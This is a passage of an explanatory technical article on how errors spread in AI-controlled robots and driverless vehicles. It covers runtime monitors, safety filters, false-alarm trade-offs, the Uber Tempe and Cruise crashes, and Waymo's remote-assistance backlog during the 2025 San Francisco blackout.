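In these theories the policy makes the first mistake, but a fault in the machine's body can also take the policy into unfamiliar situations. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this in two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. They tested the models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a seven-jointed arm.

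In one experiment, Jo and colleagues locked a joint of a robot arm for a set number of steps and then released it. The model then had to finish the task with the arm fully working, but it succeeded less often the longer the lock had lasted. They conclude that the fault had moved the robot too far from the situations the model was trained on. A long lock may also have left objects knocked over or out of reach, which even a perfect policy might not have been able to fix.

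Other tests kept the joint locked throughout. Averaged over the seven joints, the success rate fell from 95.8% to 42.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.6% to 48.4% for π0.5. Each condition covered 40 tasks with 50 attempts per task. The results for π0.5 depended heavily on the joint, and the last column adds a correction that Jo and colleagues developed, called J-PARC:

| Locked joint | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with J-PARC |
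|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |

J-PARC leaves the original model unchanged. A small network infers from recent joint movements which joint is faulty, and a second network adjusts the direction and distance of the commanded movement. To train the second network, Jo and colleagues compared runs that started from the same position, with and without a fault. The network learned to steer the gripper back when it was more than 2 cm from its fault-free path and to leave the command unchanged when it was closer.

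The correction raised the average success rate to 46.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 55.2% for π0.5. A conventional method, which recalculated each movement to suit the locked joint, slightly reduced the average for π0.5, to 46.8%, even though its inputs identified the faulty joint. Making each step as accurate as possible was evidently not enough to return the arm to its usual path.

Part of the decline is mechanical, since many tasks are nearly impossible with joint 1 or 3 locked. Jo and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all of it, because success also fell when they increased a joint's friction, which leaves every position reachable in principle. But at 300 times the normal friction, π0.5's success rates for six of the seven joints were within seven percentage points of those for a locked joint, so the motors may hardly have been able to move these joints. The release experiment is better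 evidence that errors build up, because the arm worked normally again after the release.

On a real robot that had to pick up a bowl and put it down, the unmodified π0.5 failed every trial with joint 4 or 5 locked, while J-PARC succeeded in most. The test covered a single task on a different arm. J-PARC also needs fault-free example runs for each task, which would be hard to provide for a machine that works in changing surroundings.

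### Four ways an error can spread

The shuttle has more components between its camera and its wheels than the simple model suggests, and each can enlarge an error before the next round begins. Feng and colleagues name four routes of amplification. In the shuttle, they could look like this:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Data flow | The detector misplaces a cyclist by 0.3 m in one image. The tracker divides this by 50 ms and gets a speed that is wrong by 6 m/s. |
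| Control flow | The planner enters gaps at least 2.5 m wide. It measures a 2.4 m gap as 2.6 m and drives in instead of stopping. |
| Timing | The planner finishes 2 ms late and misses its next start, so the following plan arrives 100 ms late. |
| Feedback | Braking tips the camera, which makes a pedestrian seem farther away. The planner eases the brakes, the camera levels out, and she seems close again. |

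The control-flow example shows why the size of the original error can be a poor predictor of its consequences. An error of 0.2 m makes no difference if the gap is 4 m wide, but it can cause a collision if the gap is 2.4 m wide. The simple model cannot represent such jumps because it always multiplies the error by the same factor.

Data flow, control flow and timing can enlarge an error in a single pass from camera to brakes. Feedback then returns the result to the camera and starts another pass. Feng and colleagues warn that the software may keep working from a consistent but false picture of the world. Their survey does not measure how often each route causes accidents, so the list of routes is more useful for finding possible failures than for ranking them.

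### When perception and driving policy both fail

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a probabilistic model of a driverless car to estimate how much different failures contribute to accidents. In the model, the car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state.

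An accident can happen only during a hazard. Perception may miss the hazard or detect it late, and the driving policy, which here includes the safety monitors, may respond wrongly. The model assumes that hazards arise independently of what the car does and that times between events follow exponential distributions. Popov and colleagues could not measure some failure rates, so they tried a range of values.

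These are some of the results for 9,100 hours, or about a year of non-stop driving:

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Policy fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ despite timely detection | 1.2% | about 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards, and the policy can fail only after late detection | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

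Most failures were failures of the policy after timely detection, and joint failures of perception and policy contributed little. In one experiment, the policy failed 1,000 times as often after late detection, but perception overlooked only one hazard in 100,000. Multiplying these figures suggests that joint failures added roughly 1% to the risk.

This ranking depends on the chosen values. If perception missed one hazard in 100 and nothing else changed, the same rough calculation would make joint failures about ten times as important as policy failures after timely detection. Popov and colleagues call their perception figures "very optimistic". The first two rows of the table are also hard to compare, because one uses a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time.

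The independence assumption also removes feedback from the car's behaviour to later hazards. A car that brakes late may force another driver to swerve, creating a new hazard. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a car's misbehaviour can make its surroundings more dangerous, but their model leaves this out, so it measures the risk of two failures coinciding without showing how one might lead to another.

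### When errors die out

Engineers use feedback because it usually reduces errors. In the simple model, $a$ = 1 describes a shuttle that never corrects its course, and its error grows by 0.1 m at every step. Correcting a tenth of the error at each step ($a$ = 0.9) keeps it below 1 m. With this correction and no new errors, even a large single disturbance dies away, and a deviation of 1 m shrinks to less than half within seven steps.

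The experiments also include examples of this. With joint 4 or 5 locked in simulation, π0.5 still completed more than 85% of its tasks without added correction. The Minecraft agent's controller, described earlier, tolerated many hardware errors because it could choose again at the next step. Popov and colleagues also allow for hazards that pass before the car has detected them, for instance because the vehicle ahead speeds up again.

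However, feedback can only correct deviations that the sensors detect, so a biased position estimate can keep the shuttle off its path. Correction also takes time and distance. Seven steps of the planner take 0.7 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 10.5 m. That may be acceptable on an empty road, but the shuttle would hit a pedestrian 10 m ahead before the error had halved.

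## Safety mechanisms that cause or worsen a failure

Feedback can correct an error too slowly to prevent a collision, so many systems add a safety mechanism that can overrule the AI function. This mechanism depends on its own assumptions, and if they are wrong, it can cause or worsen a failure. *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an overview of runtime protection, divides such protection into monitoring, analysing and intervening. It calls intervention the riskiest phase, because a machine's decision then directly affects the physical world, and warns that the extra hardware and software bring new failure modes.

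### How a monitor hands over control

Nesti and colleagues tested a pendulum and a rover that used the Simplex architecture, in which a runtime monitor switches control between a complex controller and a simple, verifiable one.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI function proposes commands, but they reach the machine only while the monitor allows it. The simple controller can have an easier job than the AI function. The shuttle's planner has to follow a route through traffic, whereas its fallback may only have to stop. A second copy of the planner would be a weaker safeguard because copies can share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

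Suppose the shuttle's monitor runs every 100 ms. Each time, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the shuttle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. It predicts both values for the next check, assuming the shuttle follows the planner's command.
3. It calculates whether the fallback could still stop the shuttle from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, the fallback brakes immediately.
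5. It returns control to the planner only once the shuttle is well clear of danger.

At 15 m/s, the shuttle needs 28.1 m to stop. If a parked car is 30 m ahead and the planner commands a constant speed, the predicted distance at the next check is 28.5 m, so the monitor passes the command. At that check, the predicted distance for the following one is 27 m, so the fallback brakes with 0.4 m to spare. Without the prediction in step 2, the monitor would pass the command at 28.5 m and start braking at 27 m, 1.1 m too late.

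The monitor needs the planner's command, its arrival time, and accurate information about the physical state, but not how the planner chose the command. If the distance measurement is 50 ms old, the parked car is 0.75 m closer than the monitor calculates, which exceeds the 0.4 m margin. The calculation also fails on a wet road, where the shuttle needs more distance to stop.

The shuttle's monitor also gets its obstacle data from the same tracker as the planner. If the detector misses a pedestrian, both treat the road as empty, which is a common-cause failure. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows for uncertain perception by checking each action against a set of possible states. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system distinguishes, so the paper suggests calculating only those that occur in operation.

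### Filters that alter commands

A safety filter leaves the AI function in charge but changes its unsafe commands. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. If the AI function's command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

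If the shuttle must stay at least 2 m from a parked car that is 22 m ahead, $h$ is 20 m and shrinks at the shuttle's speed $v$. The rule then becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ = 0.4 per second, the shuttle may drive at up to 8 m/s. The filter reduces a command of 12 m/s to 8 m/s and leaves a command of 6 m/s unchanged.

This simple filter assumes that the shuttle can change its speed instantly. When the parked car is 32 m ahead, the rule allows 12 m/s, but the limit falls as the shuttle approaches, and staying within it from there requires braking at 4.8 m/s², which the shuttle cannot achieve. Engineers can include acceleration limits in the rule, but then some states may have no permitted command. In such cases, the filter in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) can violate its constraints at a penalty, so that it always returns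 a command.

A safety filter for several robots can also make commands late, because it needs every robot's position and proposed command and has to account for every pair that could collide. Twenty robots form 190 such pairs. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, the joint calculation took 0.3 ms for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, about a third of the 50 ms control period.

### A limit that held only in the model

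Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. For each fallback controller, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could bring the robot back without crossing that limit. During operation, the monitor passed a command only if it predicted that the robot would remain in this recoverable region. To test the monitor, they injected a fault that reversed the main controller's steering.

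In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations of motion that they had used for the advance calculation, looking one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The real robot behaved very differently:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, depending on fallback and curve |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
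| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead made up for these omissions, but it also makes the monitor intervene earlier, sometimes when the main controller might have corrected itself.

With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each of the two fallback controllers kept the robot within 1 m when it was the only one available. When the monitor could select either one, the robot exceeded this limit three times, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to switches between the controllers during a recovery. They also recorded a false intervention that lasted one control period. The navigation software had recalculated the path, and the monitor reacted to the resulting jump in curvature.

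### What false alarms cost

Even a very reliable monitor can trigger far more false interventions than justified ones, because it checks often and real hazards are rare. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false intervention. Over 36,000 checks per hour, that averages 0.36 false interventions. If real hazards occur once every 10,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, it averages 0.000099 justified interventions per hour. False interventions then outnumber justified ones by about 3,600 to 1.

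Let $q$ be the probability that a false intervention causes harm, for instance because another vehicle runs into the back of the braking shuttle. The monitor prevents more harm than it causes only if

$$0.36\,q < 0.000099,$$

which means $q$ must be below about 2.75 in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that every hazard the monitor catches would otherwise have caused harm, that the fallback prevents that harm, and that harm from a missed hazard is as serious as harm from a false stop. If a missed hazard typically kills a pedestrian and a false stop typically dents a bumper, the monitor can be worthwhile at a much higher $q$. Counting the death as 100 times as bad as the dent raises the limit on $q$ to 2.75 in 100.

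The calculation also treats the checks as independent. A shadow that looks like a person for half a second could trigger five alarms in a row but only one intervention. If false alarms always came in groups of five, there would be 0.072 false interventions per hour, and the limit for $q$ would rise to about 14 in 10,000.

Waiting for a second alarm before intervening would hardly help against the shadow, because the shadow is still there at the next check a tenth of a second later. If the checks were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about once in 280,000 hours.

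Engineers can instead make the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more hazards. With invented catch rates, the trade-off could look like this over 10,000 hours:

| False-alarm chance per check | Hazards caught | False interventions | Net harm prevented if $q$ is 1 in 10,000 | Net harm prevented if $q$ is 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 3,600 | 0.63 | −0.81 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 360 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
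| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 36 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The monitor's most sensitive setting catches the most hazards, but it is never the best choice here, and at the higher value of $q$ it does more harm than having no monitor. Choosing the best setting requires estimating how dangerous an unnecessary intervention is, which depends as much on the traffic behind the vehicle as on the monitor.

### Tempe, 2018

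Concern about false alarms contributed to the design of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car approached at about 70 km/h. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did:

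| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
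| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was still about 110 m away. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would generally follow their lane. It never predicted her steady movement across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

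At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay started.

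The car travelled about 19 m during that second, which left about 4 m. According to the Tempe police, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At this rate, it would have needed about 21 m to stop from its speed when the delay began, and it had about 22 m. Brakes take a moment to build force, so a complete stop was unlikely, but immediate full braking could have made the impact much slower than the recorded 63 km/h.

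The software also restricted hard braking after the delay. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. After the delay, it would brake hard only if braking within these same limits could still prevent the collision. Waiting usually increases the braking required, so this condition could hardly be met unless the situation had changed in the meantime. If the collision was unavoidable, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, without braking fully to reduce the impact.

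The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system deactivated it whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Turning off Volvo's braking avoided these conflicts between the two safety mechanisms, but it also removed a protection.

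Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function (69 km/h).

The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the preliminary report in May 2018 found no faults or diagnostic messages. A check for malfunctioning components would have found nothing, because the system was designed to discard the tracking history, delay braking and deactivate Volvo's system. Uber later changed all three and introduced full automated braking for unavoidable collisions.

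### San Francisco, 2023

A fallback can also cause harm after a justified alarm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right, but still hit her.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem was designed to choose the car's response after a collision based on the location and apparent severity of the impact and the other road users involved. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. In this collision, the subsystem misclassified the impact as lateral, and the car tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath.

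Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the impact was frontal and that the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m). The subsystem had correctly detected a collision, so this was not a false alarm. Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the subsystem did not establish this before the car moved.

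Cruise estimated that this subsystem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. An event that is extremely rare for one car can therefore happen regularly across a fleet. Cruise searched old driving data and ran simulations in a review that took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so unusual. The company then changed the software so that the car would have remained stationary in this crash.

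### Switching back and forth

Even if two controllers are each stable, rapid switching between them can make a machine unstable. Take a vehicle with an error in its position and another in its heading, both measured in suitable units. At every step, controller A turns the heading error into a position error twice as large, and the position error into a heading error a tenth as large. Controller B does the reverse, doubling the position error as it becomes a heading error and shrinking the heading error to a tenth. Starting with a heading error of 1, the remaining error develops like this:

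| Step | A alone | B alone | A and B alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 16 |

Each controller would remove the error within a few steps, but the monitor always switches just before the reduction.

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps a controller in charge for a certain number of steps. If errors under either controller stay below $\kappa \rho^t$ times their initial size after $t$ steps, *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) shows that the system's state remains bounded when the dwell time $\tau$ satisfies

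$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log (1/\rho)}.$$

For the two controllers in the table, $\kappa$ is about 4.47 and $\rho$ about 0.447, so $\tau$ must exceed 1.86. If each controller runs for two steps, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size before every switch.

Simplex systems can wait for a dwell time before returning control to the AI function, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes. However, a fixed dwell time may keep the less capable fallback in control for longer than necessary. Jäger and colleagues instead return control once the robot has reached a smaller region close to its path.

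Filters can have a related problem called chattering. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations in the measurements can switch a constraint on and off many times a second. Jäger and colleagues note that the resulting jerky commands reduce performance and wear out actuators.

### Policies that rely on their filter

Developers often train a policy behind a safety filter so that it cannot crash while it learns, but the filter also hides the policy's mistakes. If a learned planner commands a shuttle to drive at 10, 12 or 15 m/s and the filter reduces all three to 8 m/s, the result is the same each time. Training then does not favor the safer command, and the planner may learn to command 15 m/s. The training data also contain few near-collisions, so the planner learns little about recovering from them.

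Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty for unsafe commands | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

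A policy trained with a safety filter did worse when run without it than a policy trained with no protection. A penalty that lowered the policy's reward for unsafe commands, even when the filter corrected them, solved most of the problem. Training with the penalty alone worked nearly as well as training with both the penalty and the filter, although the combination did better when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%).

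Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case in a simulation of three robots crossing a space with four obstacles. A policy trained behind a filter using a standard learning method collided in 98.3% of episodes once they removed the filter, although the robots reached all their goals. Training only on the commands the robots actually carried out reduced the collision rate to 8%. But with 16 robots, the policy trained this way collided in every episode because its training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

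Their remedy resembles DAgger, but the policy never has to make the mistakes itself. They generated artificial near-collisions, calculated how the filter would correct a simple controller in each, and trained the policy to copy those corrections. The policy had no collisions in episodes with three robots and collided in 7% of episodes with 16. It also controlled small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

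Some evidence suggests that policies do not always become dependent on a safety filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections as a policy for a drifting car improved, but this does not show how the policy would behave without the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training can still lead to the best possible safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy as little as possible. This guarantee covers policies that continue to run with a filter.

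Dependence on the filter may be acceptable if the filter is always present. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately trains policies to cooperate with their filter, and describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Updating the filter then changes the policy's working conditions, even if the new filter is safer. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that developers may discard a shield once the policy is optimal, but the experiments above are a good reason to test the policy without the shield first.

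### Robots that stop for good

A penalty for unsafe commands can make a policy too cautious. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the method from *CBF-RL* to three robots and four obstacles, at most about 12% of the robots reached their goals, even with the method's filter switched on, and in some settings none did. They explain that the method penalises approaching any obstacle or robot, which every route through a crowded crossing requires.

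*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) distinguishes two ways robots can get stuck. In a deadlock, they all give way to each other, or a robot classifies every forward movement as unsafe and freezes. In a livelock, they keep adjusting their movements without making progress. Each action can be safe in itself. For example, two shuttles meeting at a narrow bridge might each wait for the other to cross, and both their monitors would report no fault.

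A single vehicle can get stuck too. If an obstacle lies exactly between the vehicle and its goal, the planner may keep requesting movement straight ahead. The filter reduces this movement to zero at the edge of the safe region, and the request has no sideways part to take the vehicle around the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) finds that such unwanted resting points can occur even when the vehicle can move in any direction and the safe region has a simple shape. Filters can also create endless cycles of movement.

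Standing still can be dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing, where a shuttle that freezes is in serious danger. Robots that make little progress can also fail to keep a safe distance from each other. In *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), an existing safety controller got only 6.7% of 30 robots to their goals, and robots came too close to each other in every trial. The paper's new filter had no such violations in 150 trials, and most robots reached their goals.

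Sinhmar and colleagues propose a controller that makes deadlock unstable. Each robot speeds up or slows down slightly depending on which robot is likely to reach the contested space first. These changes increase the difference in arrival times, which makes the robots adjust their speeds more strongly until an order emerges. The method needs no communication between robots but assumes that they can sense each other early enough to react.

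### Do monitors prevent more harm than they cause?

Monitors clearly helped in some experiments. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter for robots controlled by vision-language-action models cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the robots completed their tasks about as often as before. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), no agent with a shield reached an unsafe state. In all but one of the environments, agents without a shield still reached unsafe states after training. Jäger and colleagues also tested their monitor with a neural network that steered the real robot along an urban track. The monitor intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

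The accidents do not contradict this. In Tempe, one safety mechanism delayed the braking, but the simulation suggests that another would probably have prevented the collision if Uber had left it on. Cruise's car needed some response to a collision, since driving on would also have been dangerous. Accident reports also tend to cover cases in which a safety mechanism failed, because a prevented crash rarely leads to an investigation.

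However, hazards were very common in these experiments. If two out of three episodes would otherwise end in a collision, a few unnecessary interventions hardly matter. In the shuttle example, where a hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours, the same monitor could do more harm than good. The experiments are therefore good evidence for monitoring an unreliable AI function, but weaker evidence for monitoring one that already drives well.

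To determine whether a monitor makes a particular vehicle safer, developers would need data on both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. They can run the monitor in shadow mode, in which it records when it would have intervened but does not act. This shows how often it raises false alarms and which real hazards it catches, but not how much harm its interventions would cause. To measure that harm, they would have to compare similar vehicles with the monitor on and off, and count injuries from unnecessary braking as carefully as injuries from collisions that the monitor failed to prevent. Insurance claims for cars with and without automatic emergency braking could provide such a comparison.

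The harm from a monitor's false alarms is easier to measure than the monitor's benefit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.75 in 10,000 false interventions cause harm, developers would need to observe about 11,000 false interventions without an injury. At 0.36 false interventions per hour, this would take about 30,000 hours of driving. Only about three true hazards would occur in that time. To show that the monitor catches at least 99% of hazards, developers would need to observe about 300 hazards without a miss, which would take about three million hours.

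## Remote human help as part of the control system

A driverless vehicle that has stopped because its software cannot determine what to do may need a remote assistant to get it moving again. Like a processor, the assistant can handle a limited number of requests per hour, takes time to answer each one and sometimes gives a wrong answer. How quickly one vehicle gets help therefore depends on how many other vehicles are requesting it at the same time.

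### One request

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The same set of letters includes replies from Waymo, Zoox and Motional, which develop driverless taxis.

Waymo's driving software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request, which can be as narrow as a yes-or-no question, goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant has not been watching the car and has to understand the scene from scratch. Zoox's assistants see what the vehicle's sensors detect and what it plans to do. Motional's assistants can view the exterior cameras and can approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path.

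A message takes about 150 ms each way between a Waymo car and the company's US centres, or 250 ms if the remote assistant is abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding a free assistant and waiting for that person to decide. The car controls steering and braking throughout and can reject the advice, for instance if a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

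A delayed reply is harmless as long as the vehicle can manage without it. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. But when a Waymo car asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light, it waits until an assistant answers.

### San Francisco, December 2025

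On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that they may cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that delayed the answers.

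Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to clearly exceed their usual volume, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including some caused by ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Three weeks earlier, Waymo had refused to disclose the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

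SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff trying to clear the streets called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on this hotline.

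Early explanations focused on lost connections between cars and their remote assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected this had cut cars off from their assistants. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention a network failure. Both problems may have occurred, but nobody has published evidence that lost connections caused the stops.

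Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. A car waiting in a queue for remote help still has a connection, so this fallback may not start. Like the shuttle's watchdog, the fallback reacts to a lost signal but not to a lack of useful information.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is only partly convincing, because although Waymo's managers could have taken cars off the road sooner, the rule that made a car wait for an answer was part of the cars' design.

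### How the backlog grows

To illustrate the overload with invented numbers, suppose 800 cars share ten assistants and each request takes 30 seconds. Each assistant can then answer 120 requests per hour, and all ten together can answer 1,200.

On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours. That makes 400 requests per hour, and the assistants are busy a third of the time. During a power failure, each car sends one every ten minutes. The assistants now receive 4,800 requests per hour but can still answer only 1,200, so the backlog at first grows by 60 requests per minute.

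It cannot keep growing at this rate, because a car that is waiting at one junction does not reach the next. If $n$ cars are waiting, only $800-n$ are driving and sending new requests. The number of waiting cars then changes at an hourly rate of

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = 6\,(800-n) - 1200.$$

This reaches zero when 600 cars are waiting. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, the backlog develops like this:

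| Minutes since the power failure | Cars waiting | New requests per minute | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | under 1 minute |
| 5 | 236 | 56 | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 379 | 42 | 19 minutes |
| 20 | 519 | 28 | 26 minutes |
| 60 | 599 | 20 | 30 minutes |

After an hour, three quarters of the fleet is standing still, and new requests have fallen to 20 per minute, which is exactly what the assistants can handle. A manager who looked only at incoming requests might think the problem was over. The number of waiting cars and how long they have waited would be better warning signs.

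Doubling the number of assistants would still leave 400 cars waiting, and preventing the backlog would take 40 assistants. Reducing the fleet to 200 cars would also prevent it, because ten assistants could answer all their requests. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and reduces the number of available vehicles if necessary. The reduction has to happen quickly, since nearly half the fleet in the example is stuck after ten minutes. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and did not immediately cancel trips already under way.

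The model does not account for traffic, in which a stalled car can block another, which may then send its own request. If this doubled the number of requests from each car still moving, 700 cars would end up waiting instead of 600.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 people could have done the resulting 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. The total workload is therefore unlikely to explain the backlog on its own. The requests may have taken longer to answer, or only a few of the assistants may have been available for them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to reveal how often their vehicles receive help, so outsiders cannot check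 this.

### Why ordinary planning misses it

Waymo says it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Planning from such averages works well if cars ask for help independently of each other. In the example, the assistants would receive an average of 67 requests in ten minutes on a normal day and could answer 200. If the requests were independent, the standard deviation would be about 8, which puts 200 requests 16 standard deviations above the average. A planner who assumed independence would conclude that an overload was practically impossible, and might reduce the staff.

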